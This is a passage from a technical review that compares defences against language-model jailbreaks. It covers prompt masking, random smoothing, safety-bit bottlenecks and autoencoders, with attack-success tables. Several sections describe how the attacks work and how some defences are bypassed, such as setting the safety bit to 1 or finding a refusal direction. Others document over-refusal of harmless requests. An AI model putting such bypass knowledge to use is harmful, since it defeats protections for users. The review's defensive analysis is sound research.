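People have to supply the expected answer that the loss requires for every training prompt. Liu and colleagues started from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, and used two existing attacks, GCG and PAIR, to turn each request into a jailbreak. GCG requires access to a model's weights, while PAIR only requires sending prompts and reading the answers. They used 400 prompts from each attack for training and 120 for testing. They also trained on 400 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

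This gave 1,200 prompts, each with an expected answer, which for attacks was a refusal. The extractor therefore learns what to treat as harmful from labelled examples, as a classifier would.

If all attacks have much the same expected answer, the model needs little more information about them than a single bit indicating whether to refuse or answer. IBProtector's mask lets through far more information because it must also leave harmless questions answerable.

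### Random masking as the alternative

Several other defences alter prompts without learning which parts matter. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that the strings GCG adds to a request are fragile. Randomly altering 10% of a string's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for some types of change.

SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each and collects the model's answers. A judge function labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. If one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability a, the probability that the vote blocks the attack is

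P(blocked) = Σ C(N,t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N,t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least k characters of its added string have changed. They call this a simplifying assumption, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) builds on their framework to give SmoothLLM a probabilistic certificate. The assumption concerns added strings, so it offers no guarantee against a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences.

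RA-LLM removes random tokens instead of changing characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that random character changes can make ordinary questions unintelligible, so semantic smoothing uses a language model to summarise or paraphrase the prompt. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes that most defences in this family need a second language model, which adds computation and may also need defending. The same concern applies to IBProtector's extractor.

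### Results

Liu and colleagues tested IBProtector on Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-2-7B, open models from 2023 that are now several generations old. They compared it with these three random or rewriting defences and with three others: fine-tuning the target model on the same kind of labelled data; unlearning, which trains the target model to forget harmful prompts; and Self Defense, which uses a second instance of the model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

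Each cell gives the result for Vicuna and then for LLaMA-2, in per cent. The first three result columns show attack success rates. "New attacks" are three types absent from IBProtector's training data.

| Defence | PAIR | GCG | New attacks | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 / 67.5 | 82.5 / 27.5 | 88.6 / 29.0 | 97.8 / 98.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 62.5 / 47.5 | 32.5 / 12.5 | 26.8 / 5.1 | 94.8 / 97.0 |
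| Unlearning | 66.7 / 49.2 | 40.8 / 12.5 | 28.3 / 5.1 | 92.2 / 97.4 |
| Self Defense | 44.2 / 45.0 | 12.5 / 11.7 | 28.7 / 8.7 | 79.6 / 92.6 |
| SmoothLLM, one copy | 68.3 / 43.3 | 24.2 / 4.2 | 81.1 / 35.5 | 90.9 / 95.2 |
| RA-LLM | 34.2 / 40.0 | 8.3 / 4.2 | 54.1 / 2.2 | 95.2 / 97.0 |
| Semantic smoothing | 20.0 / 40.8 | 1.7 / 10.0 | 49.2 / 5.1 | 95.7 / 96.5 |
| IBProtector | 19.2 / 16.7 | 1.7 / 0.8 | 18.9 / 0.7 | 96.5 / 97.0 |

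IBProtector has or ties for the lowest attack success rate in every column, and it barely reduces the share of harmless questions that the models answer. For the attacks in its training data, its lead over semantic smoothing on Vicuna is only one of 120 test prompts (19.2% against 20.0%). The advantage is much clearer on LLaMA-2, where PAIR succeeded 20 times against IBProtector and at least 48 times against every other defence. It is also clear for the new attacks on Vicuna.

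The attacks were all prepared against undefended models, and an attacker who adapted to IBProtector succeeded far more often.

SmoothLLM looks weaker against GCG here than it might in normal use, because Liu and colleagues matched the computation used by the other defences by giving it only one copy of each prompt, which left nothing to vote on. If every GCG prompt had the same 24.2% chance of getting past one copy on Vicuna, using ten copies would reduce the attack's success rate to about 1.7% by the formula above, the same as against IBProtector. Real prompts vary in how likely they are to get through, so the reduction would probably be smaller. Voting would probably not help against PAIR, because it makes the more likely outcome even more likely. The same calculation gives PAIR a success rate of about 82%, up from 68.3% with one copy.

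An attack generally counts as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals, even if the answer is harmless. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the answers from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. Undefended LLaMA-2 averaged 1.617 under PAIR, so at most 21% of its answers can have scored 4 or 5, although its success rate based on the phrase list was 67.5%. IBProtector reduced the average score to 1.125 and the success rate to 16.7%, so it did help, but it prevented less harm on this model than the drop in success rate suggests.

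One of the paper's examples shows how the two measures can diverge. A PAIR prompt asked LLaMA-2 how a content creator could make their work visible to a large audience, and the undefended model gave ordinary advice. After masking, the model called the question unclear and potentially harmful, and declined to help. This reply counts as a blocked attack under the phrase list, but it would be an over-refusal for a user who asked in good faith.

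The figures for harmless questions have a similar limitation, because they measure whether the model answered, not whether it answered correctly. Masking could remove a detail that the answer depends on without affecting the score. Liu and colleagues also tried 100 harmless questions containing mild swear words and found that most of the filters had little effect. Those questions test whether the filters can handle swear words, which is easier than telling a harmless question about a dangerous subject from a harmful one.

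### Other models, encoded requests and running cost

An extractor trained on Vicuna-13B can also filter prompts for other models. Liu and colleagues tested this with Vicuna-7B, LLaMA-2-7B, ChatGLM3-6B, Mistral-7B, and the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. They report that the learned masks reduced attack success on these models, which were not used to train the extractor, whereas SmoothLLM did not help much, even with four copies of the prompt. The evidence from ChatGPT and GPT-4 is weaker because the attacks rarely succeeded against them even without a defence.

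Another test on GPT-4 used 50 harmful requests and four kinds of encoding. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 0%, 30%, 52% or 56%, depending on the encoding. IBProtector reduced the last three figures to 18%, 26% and 24%. However, Liu and colleagues applied every defence to the plain text and then encoded the result. An attacker would send already encoded text, so a deployed filter would have to score tokens of unreadable text. The test measures whether masking plain words still matters after encoding, but not whether the filter can handle encoded prompts.

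IBProtector adds little running time, raising the average per prompt from 4.59 to 4.89 seconds, or about 7%. With one copy of the prompt, SmoothLLM took 4.73 seconds and semantic smoothing took 9.28, and using more copies multiplies those times. Training IBProtector's extractor took 15 to 25 minutes for each target model.

### What changes with the settings

Liu and colleagues varied α from 0 to 50 and r from 0.1 to 0.9 on Vicuna under PAIR. When α was large, the model answered a sharply lower share of harmless questions. This fits the analysis of the compactness term, because at r = 0.5 a dominant penalty pushes every score towards 0.5 and turns the learned mask into random masking of half the prompt.

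Lowering r penalises keeping a token more than dropping it, so full stops replace more words. Attack success fell, but so did the share of harmless questions answered. When few words are left, the model tends to reply that it is sorry but the request is unclear. That reply contains a phrase from the refusal list, so it counts as a successful defence even though the model has not recognised any harm.

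The choice of filler involves the same trade-off. Liu and colleagues replaced the full stop with other fillers and measured how successful PAIR was.

| Filler | Vicuna: attack success | Vicuna: harmless answered | LLaMA-2: attack success | LLaMA-2: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 19.2% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 97.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 16.7% | 96.1% | 10.8% | 95.7% |
| Unknown-word marker | 12.5% | 92.6% | 8.3% | 92.2% |
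| Space | 5.8% | 92.6% | 28.3% | 97.8% |
| Random tokens | 2.5% | 89.6% | 1.7% | 67.4% |

On both models, fillers that blocked more attacks left the same number of harmless questions answered or fewer. Random tokens almost stopped PAIR on LLaMA-2, but the model also declined about a third of the trivia questions. Liu and colleagues conclude from a statistical test (p = 0.54) that the choice of filler makes no significant difference. But that test ranks the fillers across all measures together. Fillers that rank well at blocking attacks tend to rank badly on harmless questions, so the differences partly cancel out.

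Another variant lets each decision to keep or drop a token depend on the preceding few. With this variant, Vicuna answered 99.2% of the harmless questions, more than the undefended model, but PAIR's success rate rose to 24.2% and GCG's to 9.2%. Prompts also took about 21% longer to process.

A larger extractor helped little. With LLaMA-2 as the target, PAIR's success rate was 16.7% when TinyLlama was the extractor and 15.0% or 22.5% when a seven-billion-parameter model replaced it, depending on the model. Retraining the whole extractor worked less well than retraining only its final part, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the small amount of training data.

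### Compression or highlighting

In the information-bottleneck account of IBProtector, compression removes the wording that makes the model comply. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the mask highlights the words most likely to be unsafe so that the model can recognise them. A supervised filter could highlight those words without much compression.

IBProtector masks little of the prompt, despite a prior of 0.5, which suggests that it works more by highlighting than by compression. Liu and colleagues found that masked attack prompts scored above 0.75 against the originals on two standard measures of text similarity, about the same as prompts with 10% masked at random. In the stock-price example, the mask left the harmful request almost whole and kept some of the attacker's string, which is hard to describe as compression to a minimum.

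The choice of tokens to mask matters. RA-LLM removes tokens at random, and PAIR succeeded against it in 34.2% of attempts on Vicuna and 40.0% on LLaMA-2, compared with 19.2% and 16.7% for IBProtector. The transfer to other models is further evidence that the mask works by highlighting harmful words. If the extractor had learned a signal specific to Vicuna, other models would be unlikely to respond to it, whereas any model with safety training should recognise a request whose harmful words are exposed.

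Disrupting the prompt probably explains some of the gain too. The fillers that garbled prompts the most also blocked the most attacks, and the model refused in the content-creator example even though there was no visible harmful request for the mask to highlight.

Labels alone do not seem to explain the results, because fine-tuning Vicuna on labelled refusals still left PAIR with a 62.5% success rate. But that rate is surprisingly high for a model trained on 400 refusals to the same attack. Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning in a plain question-and-answer format but testing in the model's own chat format, and this mismatch may have weakened the baseline.

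A better control, missing from the comparison, would be to train TinyLlama on the same 1,200 prompts to classify each one as an attack or not, then refuse the attacks. If that worked as well as IBProtector, masking would add little beyond the labels. Setting α = 0, which removes the compactness and continuity penalties, tests compression more directly, but Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. On the available evidence, most of the gain comes from supervised selection of words and some from disruption, and there is little sign that compression is responsible.

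### Limits that the authors acknowledge

IBProtector cannot refuse anything by itself. Liu and colleagues state that the main defence is the target model's safety training, which has to recognise the harmful words that remain after masking. The main results are consistent with this, since with the default filter, PAIR, GCG and the new attacks all succeeded less often on LLaMA-2 than on Vicuna, which has less safety training. A model that had lost its safety training would probably answer the masked request.

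The masked prompts also differ from normal text. A model that was not used to train the extractor may react unpredictably to sentences full of stray full stops, so Liu and colleagues recommend a separate extractor for each target model. They did not test the defence on images or long toxic documents. Their conference slides list measuring and tuning the amount of compression as future work.

Training a separate extractor for a closed model is difficult because the owner does not give outsiders the gradients that the loss requires. Liu and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning instead. The extractor would try different masks and receive a reward when the model's answer resembled the expected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the extractor. The published reward has a minus sign in front of the similarity, presumably by mistake, since maximising it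 would make answers less like the expected ones. Liu and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning method because it would need many examples, and attacks on the closed models of the time succeeded too rarely to provide them.

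## A discrete bottleneck between the layers

IBProtector relies on the model to recognise harm in the words left unmasked. Safe Transformer, which Feng and colleagues built on Meta's small chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, instead adds a module halfway through the layers that turns the prompt's hidden states into a short code. One bit of that code determines whether the model answers or refuses. An operator can read the bit to see how the model has classified a request, or set it by hand to override that classification.

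### The Free Transformer

The design comes from work on text generation unrelated to safety. An ordinary language model only chooses one token at a time. It starts a film review without first choosing whether the review will be favourable, and has to infer this from the words it has already produced. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) adds a random code at the model's middle layer so that such choices can be made once. The code has 16 bits per token, or 65,536 possible values.

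During training, an encoder reads the whole text and picks codes that fit it. The encoder could simply copy the text into the codes, so the loss includes a KL term that penalises information in the codes above a set allowance. Fleuret tried several allowances on strings that contained a repeated letter at a random position. With the smallest allowance, the model behaved like an ordinary one. As the allowance grew, the codes came to hold the letter's position, then the position and the random noise in the string, and finally the entire string, at which point the model generated incorrect text.

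This penalty limits how much information the encoder passes to the upper layers about the text they are learning to produce, but not how much they receive about the prompt. In Fleuret's model, the middle block takes its queries from the hidden state x and its keys and values from x + r, where r is a vector made from the code, so the full hidden state always gets through. Feng and colleagues drop x from the keys and values and add one bit that they train with labels.

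### Inside the module

A prompt passes through Safe Transformer in seven steps:

1. The lower half of the layers processes the prompt as usual and produces a hidden state h for each token.
2. A bidirectional encoder, an attention block in which every position can draw on the whole prompt, reads these hidden states.
3. A linear layer turns the encoder's output at each position into 1 + H scores. The score z₀ is for the safety bit, and the other H are for unsupervised bits, which have no labels.
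4. The safety bit s is 1, meaning safe, if z₀ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The system uses z₀ at the last token of the prompt or its average over all the tokens, and keeps the same s for the whole answer.
5. The H unsupervised bits select one of 2ᴴ codes, u, for each position.
6. A linear read-out layer converts s and u into a vector r the size of a hidden state.
7. A decoder block combines h and r by cross-attention and passes the result to the upper half of the layers, which produce the next token.

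Cross-attention means that the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another:

Q = hW_Q, K = rW_K, V = rW_V

Each W is a matrix of trained weights. The hidden states determine where each position attends, but the information it receives comes only from the code.

### Two training stages

The encoder learns to classify prompts before the rest of the model learns to act on the result. Feng and colleagues gave it 36,000 labelled prompts. Half were ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca-GPT4, labelled safe (y = 1). The other half came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, and had drawn at least one unsafe answer there (y = 0). The rest of the model stays fixed in this stage, and the loss, averaged over the positions in the prompt, is

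loss₁ = −[y ln σ(z₀) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(z₀))] + Σ KL[pₕ ‖ 0.5]

The function σ turns a score into a probability, and pₕ is the probability that unsupervised bit h is 1. The first term is the usual loss for a binary classifier, and the KL term pushes each pₕ towards 1/2.

The only prediction target in this loss is the safety label, which has its own bit. Storing information in the unsupervised bits therefore doesn't lower the loss, and the best solution is for them to carry none.

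In the other stage, the encoder and lower layers stay fixed while the read-out layer, the decoder block and small additions to the upper layers learn to obey the bit. Feng and colleagues paired each of 9,000 Alpaca-GPT4 prompts with its helpful answer and s = 1, and again with s = 0 and a refusal picked at random from 12 stock phrases. The model learns to predict the answer's tokens:

loss₂ = −Σ ln p(yₜ | y<ₜ, x, s)

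Each prompt appears with both answers, so only the bit determines which one the model should give. All the refusals in this stage are of harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of data visualisation. The upper layers learn to refuse when s is 0, without having to detect harm themselves.

### Attack success

Feng and colleagues tested the system on three sets of harmful questions: AdversarialQA (500 questions), DangerousQA (200) and CatQA (550). They asked each question directly and in three jailbreak formats, all prepared without knowledge of the defence. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Llama model on the 9,000 helpful answers alone. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Where Safe Transformer has two figures, the first is for the safety bit taken from the last token and the second for the bit taken from the average.

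| Questions | Format | Llama | Fine-tuned Llama | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | Direct | 33.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 / 3.4 |
| AdversarialQA | Template A | 35.6 | 21.4 | 2.4 / 3.8 |
| AdversarialQA | Template B | 10.8 | 6.6 | 0 / 0 |
| AdversarialQA | Suffix | 29.6 | 5.8 | 20.4 / 18.6 |
| DangerousQA | Mean of four | 17.0 | 14.3 | 0 / 0 |
| CatQA | Mean of four | 28.1 | 25.5 | 0.2 / 0 |
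| All | Mean | 24.13 | 16.59 | 2.19 / 2.15 |

The average attack success rate fell by 91%, and almost no attacks succeeded on two of the three question sets, DangerousQA and CatQA. On AdversarialQA with an added suffix, however, Safe Transformer let through more than three times as many attacks as plain fine-tuning, and this format accounts for roughly three-quarters of its remaining average. The abstract's claim of "near-zero" success, 0–0.7%, fits DangerousQA and CatQA but doesn't cover this format or two other AdversarialQA formats, where 2.4–3.8% of attacks succeeded.

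Feng and colleagues suggest that AdversarialQA differs from the prompts used to train the encoder and that the suffix shifts the safety score. The success rates support misclassification as the cause. If the model refuses whenever s is 0, as it did on every prompt in a separate test, then each success must come from a prompt the encoder marked safe. If such prompts succeed as often as they do against unmodified Llama, 29.6% of the time, then a success rate of 20.4% would mean that the encoder marked about 69% of these harmful questions as safe.

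The abstract compares Safe Transformer with "safety fine-tuning", but the fine-tuned baseline is weaker than that name suggests because it was trained only on helpful answers, with no refusals and none of the 18,000 unsafe prompts. The gap between the two models therefore reflects both the new module and a large set of safety labels.

### The cost to harmless requests

XSTest mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that resemble them. Safe Transformer refused 99.5% of the harmful questions but answered only about 32% of the harmless ones. Unmodified Llama refused 42.0% of the harmful questions and answered 94.8% of the harmless ones. Safe Transformer refused, for example, a question about how to kill a Python process, an everyday programming task.

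The encoder had seemed almost perfect on held-out prompts from its own training sources. The average score was about +17 for safe prompts and −14 for unsafe ones. A score of −14.33 corresponds to a probability of about one in 1.7 million that the prompt is safe. But the safe and unsafe prompts came from separate datasets, so the encoder could do well by learning the subjects and phrasings typical of each dataset. Training on general instructions would expose it to few harmless questions on alarming subjects, which are what XSTest contains. Feng and colleagues also blame narrow training data and expect more varied prompts to help.

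The model also lost some of its general ability.

| Test, accuracy in % | Llama | Fine-tuned Llama | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.0 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 44.8 | 45.7 | 40.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 46.2 | 45.6 | 41.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 36.1 | 33.6 | 24.0 |

Safe Transformer lost 12 points in mathematics, a third of its correct answers. Feng and colleagues note that the training data contained no mathematics, and suggest that the bottleneck may also discard some of the model's step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same helpful answers lowered the score by only 2.5 points, so most of the loss must come from the module or from the way training fitted the model to it. The paper doesn't make clear whether the encoder chose the safety bit in these tests or the researchers fixed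 it at 1. If they fixed it, the scores don't reflect any wrongful refusals the encoder would have caused.

### Setting the bit by hand

Fixing the safety bit separates the judgement from the behaviour that follows it.

| Setting on XSTest | Harmless questions answered | Harmful questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Bit fixed at 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Bit fixed at 1 | 95.2% | 39.0% |
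| Encoder chooses, last token | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Encoder chooses, average | 32.4% | 99.5% |

When the bit is 0, the model refuses every question, including harmful ones, although its training paired 0 only with harmless questions. When the bit is 1, the model behaves much like the original Llama, including its rather weak tendency to refuse. Almost all the over-refusal must therefore come from the encoder's classification errors, which a better classifier could correct without any change to the upper layers.

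This helps anyone who wants to know why a model refused, since the reason for most refusals is visible in one bit. It also gives an attacker who has the weights an easy target. Feng and colleagues criticise defences that rely on an external detector because someone can bypass or remove it, but setting their own bit to 1 removes the protection just as completely. They acknowledge the risk of misuse and say that a deployed system would need to restrict access to the bit.

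The row for a bit fixed at 1 also serves as a control for the bottleneck. The decoder block still takes its keys and values from the code, but the model refuses slightly fewer harmful questions than it did without the module. The module therefore gives no measurable protection on this test unless the classifier sets the bit to 0.

### How the prompt gets past the code

In operation, the unsupervised bits, u, carry no information about the prompt, although they are meant to convey its meaning. Safe Transformer ignores the encoder's scores for these bits and draws them at random for every token, including the prompt's tokens. The whole code therefore carries at most one bit of information about the prompt, the safety bit. Fleuret's model, by contrast, uses the encoder for the prompt and draws random codes only for new tokens.

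Feng and colleagues' own experiment is consistent with this. They held the safety bit at 1 and generated answers with ten different draws of u. A request for three health tips produced nine different answers, a request to describe photosynthesis produced six, and a question about the capital of France produced the same answer every time. They conclude that the unsupervised bits affect style and wording but not facts, although they write in their abstract that these bits encode the content needed for generation.

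If the code were the only route to the upper layers, they could not distinguish the question about France from the one about photosynthesis, because s is 1 for both and u is random. The model answers both, so information about the prompt must reach them some other way.

The equations show one such route. Because the read-out layer is linear, the vector at position j is rⱼ = s·a + b(uⱼ), where a is a fixed vector for the safety bit and b(uⱼ) is the vector for that position's random code. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, the attention step returns

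Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ W_V = s·aW_V + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ b(uⱼ)W_V

The weights add up to 1, so the term with the safety bit is the same at every position. The rest is a mixture of random vectors. The weights in that mixture depend on the queries, which depend on the uncompressed hidden states, so the weights can carry information about the prompt.

It would be a strange way to transmit a whole question, though, because the upper layers would have to recover its meaning from the proportions in which the block had mixed random vectors that change with every draw. A residual connection that adds h to the result is a much more likely route. Feng and colleagues don't say whether their decoder block has one, but Fleuret's blocks do, and without one it would be hard to explain how the modified model still scores 70.7% on ARC-Easy.

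With a residual connection, the module adds one fixed vector to every hidden state when the prompt looks safe and omits it otherwise. The random codes also add some noise. Adding a fixed vector removes no information, which is an easy case of the result that Noorbakhsh and colleagues proved for residual adapters. The noise could remove a little, and may be part of why the model got worse at mathematics.

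### A classifier with a switch

Safe Transformer is best understood as a prompt classifier joined to a refusal switch. The encoder compresses the prompt to one bit, but that bit serves as an instruction to the upper layers, which still receive the rest of the prompt by another path. The random codes and KL penalty, which resemble an information bottleneck, do not seem to provide any protection.

As with IBProtector, the obvious control is a plain classifier. It would use the same encoder, trained on the same 36,000 prompts, to return a stock refusal whenever the score is negative and otherwise run Llama unchanged. It should refuse the same prompts, because s = 0 already leads to a refusal every time. It would also preserve Llama's performance (36.1% on GSM8K and 46.2% on MMLU) on the questions the encoder let through. Feng and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their results give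 no reason to prefer the module to the classifier alone, except perhaps the convenience of a single network.

Explicit classification can work well without any bottleneck. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, Li and Kim (2025) argue that ordinary safety training rests on the wrong assumption that a model will learn to classify safety as a side effect of learning to refuse. They add a special token used only to classify the request and the partial answer as benign or malicious, and this prediction then guides the model's choice of words. According to the paper's project page, the method reduced attack success from 93% to below 1% in several jailbreak settings, with less than 20% overhead. These results can't be compared directly with Safe Transformer's because the models and attacks differ. Li and Kim's model repeats the classification at each step, whereas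 Safe Transformer classifies only the prompt and so cannot react if the answer turns harmful partway through.

### Autoencoders between the layers

Other systems put an autoencoder inside the model. This network converts its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code. In *LatentGuard*, Shu, Li and Li (2025) fine-tune a model to explain its refusals and acceptances, then train a variational autoencoder on the activations of one of its middle layers. The code has 52 labelled dimensions: 30 for the subject of the prompt, 21 for the type of attack and one for whether the prompt is benign. Another 2,000 unlabelled dimensions hold the other information needed for reconstruction. To make the model refuse, the system raises the attack dimensions, lowers the benign one and replaces the original activations with the decoded result. The opposite adjustments make the model answer.

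The table shows the share of prompts refused, in per cent, for two open models, Qwen3-8B and then Mistral-7B.

| Prompts | Original model | After fine-tuning | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 / 0.7 | 41.4 / 10.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Harmful, direct | 3.9 / 3.1 | 98.4 / 99.2 | 100 / 100 |
| Jailbreak set A | 2.3 / 0 | 94.4 / 93.7 | 97.7 / 100 |
| Jailbreak set B | 0.7 / 0.7 | 79.0 / 87.5 | 92.2 / 98.4 |
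| Jailbreak set C | 0 / 0 | 91.4 / 85.9 | 99.2 / 99.2 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the extra refusals. The autoencoder mainly removes the over-refusal that fine-tuning caused, and this benefit probably would not carry over to real use. The paper describes one setting for harmful prompts and the opposite setting for harmless ones, and the researchers appear to have applied each based on the known type of prompt. If so, the results show that the dimensions steer the model, but not that the system can identify which setting a prompt needs. A deployed version would need a classifier to choose the setting, and its mistakes would bring back both harmful answers and needless refusals.

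The refusal rates for the original models also need careful interpretation. Qwen3-8B refused only 3.9% of the direct harmful requests, but an AI judge gave its answers an average safety score of 0.89 out of 1, so many answers that did not count as refusals must have been fairly harmless.

The autoencoder also does not clearly limit how much information passes through. Shu and colleagues report a KL divergence below 1. If that were the total in nats, the code could carry at most 1.44 bits about the activations, far too little to reconstruct them. It is more likely an average over the 2,052 dimensions, in which case the limit could be as high as about 2,960 bits per token.

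*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) describes a conditional autoencoder that works at the other end of the network. It edits the final hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B at every step of generation, just before the model converts that state into token probabilities. The language model stays frozen, and the autoencoder learns from labels that mark prompts as toxic or non-toxic. No residual connection can carry information around an edit at this point, but the paper identifies a different obstacle, which is that wanted and unwanted information overlap. In real text, the topic alone is enough to predict whether a text is toxic 71.4% of the time. If toxic and non-toxic texts were equally common, the topic would hold at least 0.14 bits of information about toxicity, and no method could remove that information without also damaging the topic.

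The best evidence that restricting information between layers can stop attacks comes from a component that nobody trained for safety. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, typically with 16 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. Researchers usually train these autoencoders to study what a model represents. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, insert ready-made ones into six open models and replace the complete hidden state at one middle layer with its reconstruction:

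ĥ = W_dec · ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

The later layers receive only ĥ, so there is no path around the module, whereas Safe Transformer has one. Against a white-box attack that uses gradients and 500 optimisation steps, the median attack success rate across the models fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. Against a white-box attack that does not use gradients, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%. According to the text, these attacks were optimised with the autoencoder in place, but according to a figure caption, they were carried over from the undefended models, which would be an easier test.

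Saiyed and colleagues also varied how many features were active at once in Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google. The attacks in this test came from undefended models. The middle column gives a rough upper limit on capacity, which is the number of bits needed to identify which of the 16,384 features are active, plus 16 bits for the value of each active feature.

| Active features per token | Maximum capacity, bits | Attack success rate |
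|---|---|---|
| 11 | 300 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 940 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 1,700 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 3,400 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 7,200 | 21.2% |

Attack success rose steadily with the number of active features. Labels or a refusal switch cannot explain this, so it is better evidence that the restriction itself has an effect than anything in the Safe Transformer results. But a code with fewer features also reconstructs the hidden state less accurately, and a badly damaged model would fail to answer any question, harmful or not. Saiyed and colleagues report that the trade-off between protection and ordinary performance depends on the layer and is best in the middle of the network. Some of the fall in attack success with fewer features may therefore come from general disruption, as it probably did with the fillers that garbled IBProtector's prompts.

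## Reducing the dimension of hidden states

Teo and colleagues also replace the hidden state at one layer, but instead of a sparse autoencoder they use a simpler module that passes the hidden state through fewer dimensions. The module is meant to defend against attackers who manipulate hidden states directly. Halving the number of dimensions still leaves about 2,000 times the capacity that one token needs, so any protection must come from something other than limited capacity.

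### Width and linear directions

A model represents a concept linearly when there is a direction w in the space of hidden states for which the weighted sum w·x is high if x is the hidden state of a prompt with the concept, and low otherwise. This helps safety training, because later layers can detect a harmful request with a single weighted sum. However, an attacker can look for the same direction and use it to switch refusal off.

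Teo and colleagues argue that abstract concepts become linear only in wide models. They ran prompts about pleasant and unpleasant events through models of several sizes and plotted the hidden states along their two main directions of variation. In the last layer, the two kinds of prompt formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in narrower ones. Linear probes, which classify using a single weighted sum, were also clearly more accurate above about 2,000 dimensions. They chose emotion because the smallest models had no safety-trained versions.

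This comparison does not isolate the effect of width, since the wider models also have many more parameters. The paper's result for Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct also counts against the argument, because narrow hidden states did not protect that model. Its hidden states have only 896 numbers each, yet under attack it refused 1% of harmful requests and 91% of harmless ones.

The theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1 on N examples. For linear functions whose weights have length at most L, it is no more than L‖X‖/N, where ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the N hidden states. If those numbers are standard normal, ‖X‖ is about √(ND), so

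complexity ≲ L√(D/N)

Halving the width D lowers this bound by 29%. Teo and colleagues infer that an effective attack direction becomes harder to find.

That inference is weak, because the attacker only needs to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, not fit arbitrary labels. If a single coordinate encoded harmfulness, keeping only that coordinate would minimise the complexity and still separate the prompts perfectly. Lower complexity also usually means a direction fitted to a few examples works better on new ones, which would help the attacker.

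### A narrow module after one layer

The main defence inserts an autoencoder between two layers:

x̂ = g(x W_down W_up)

W_down reduces the D numbers of the hidden state to K, W_up expands them back to D, and g is a nonlinear activation function. The paper calls the module linear, although only the part inside the brackets is. As with the sparse autoencoders, the next layer receives only x̂, so no information bypasses the module.

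K is half the model's hidden width, which is 2,048 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1,536 for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT and 1,792 for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The K values of 64 and 96 in one of the paper's lists of settings are for its other defence.

Training uses harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers:

loss = E_harmful[−ln p(y|x)] + η E_harmless[−ln p(y|x)]

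The weight η (α in the paper) sets how much the harmless answers count. Without the second term, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything. Neither term penalises information, so only K limits how much gets through.

The harmful set has 256 prompts, and the model being trained generated the answers to the harmless prompts. Gemma tended to learn to answer everything, so Teo and colleagues gave it 586 refusals and reduced η from 1 to 0.1. On Llama, varying η between 0.8 and 1.2 made little difference.

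### Before and after the attack

Teo and colleagues tested each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They too counted refusals with a phrase list, and they used a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, to label answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. Arrows in the table point from the score without the attack to the score with it. The fine-tuned models were trained on the same data but without the module, and all their scores were measured under attack.

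| Model | Harmful refused, % | Harmful answered safely or refused, % | Harmless refused, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 97 → 3 | 99 → 14 | 0 → 100 | 1.12 → 1.58 |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | 55 | 35 | 99 | 1.07 |
| Llama-2, module | 100 → 95 | 100 → 97 | 0 → 30 | 1.08 → 1.08 |
| Gemma, original | 92 → 41 | 96 → 55 | 0 → 62 | 1.27 → 1.72 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0 | 54 | 75 | 1.56 |
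| Gemma, module | 99 → 82 | 99 → 83 | 7 → 41 | 1.24 → 2.50 |
| Qwen2, original | 99 → 11 | 99 → 18 | 1 → 91 | 1.44 → 1.77 |
| Qwen2, fine-tuned | 8 | 19 | 98 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2, module | 85 → 23 | 92 → 51 | 3 → 74 | 1.22 → 1.47 |

The attack makes the model answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. The 30% refusal rate on harmless requests for Llama with the module therefore measures how well the attack still works, and an ordinary user would not encounter those refusals. Without the attack, the same model refused none of the harmless requests. Teo and colleagues' statement that it can answer 70% of benign prompts refers to the model under attack.

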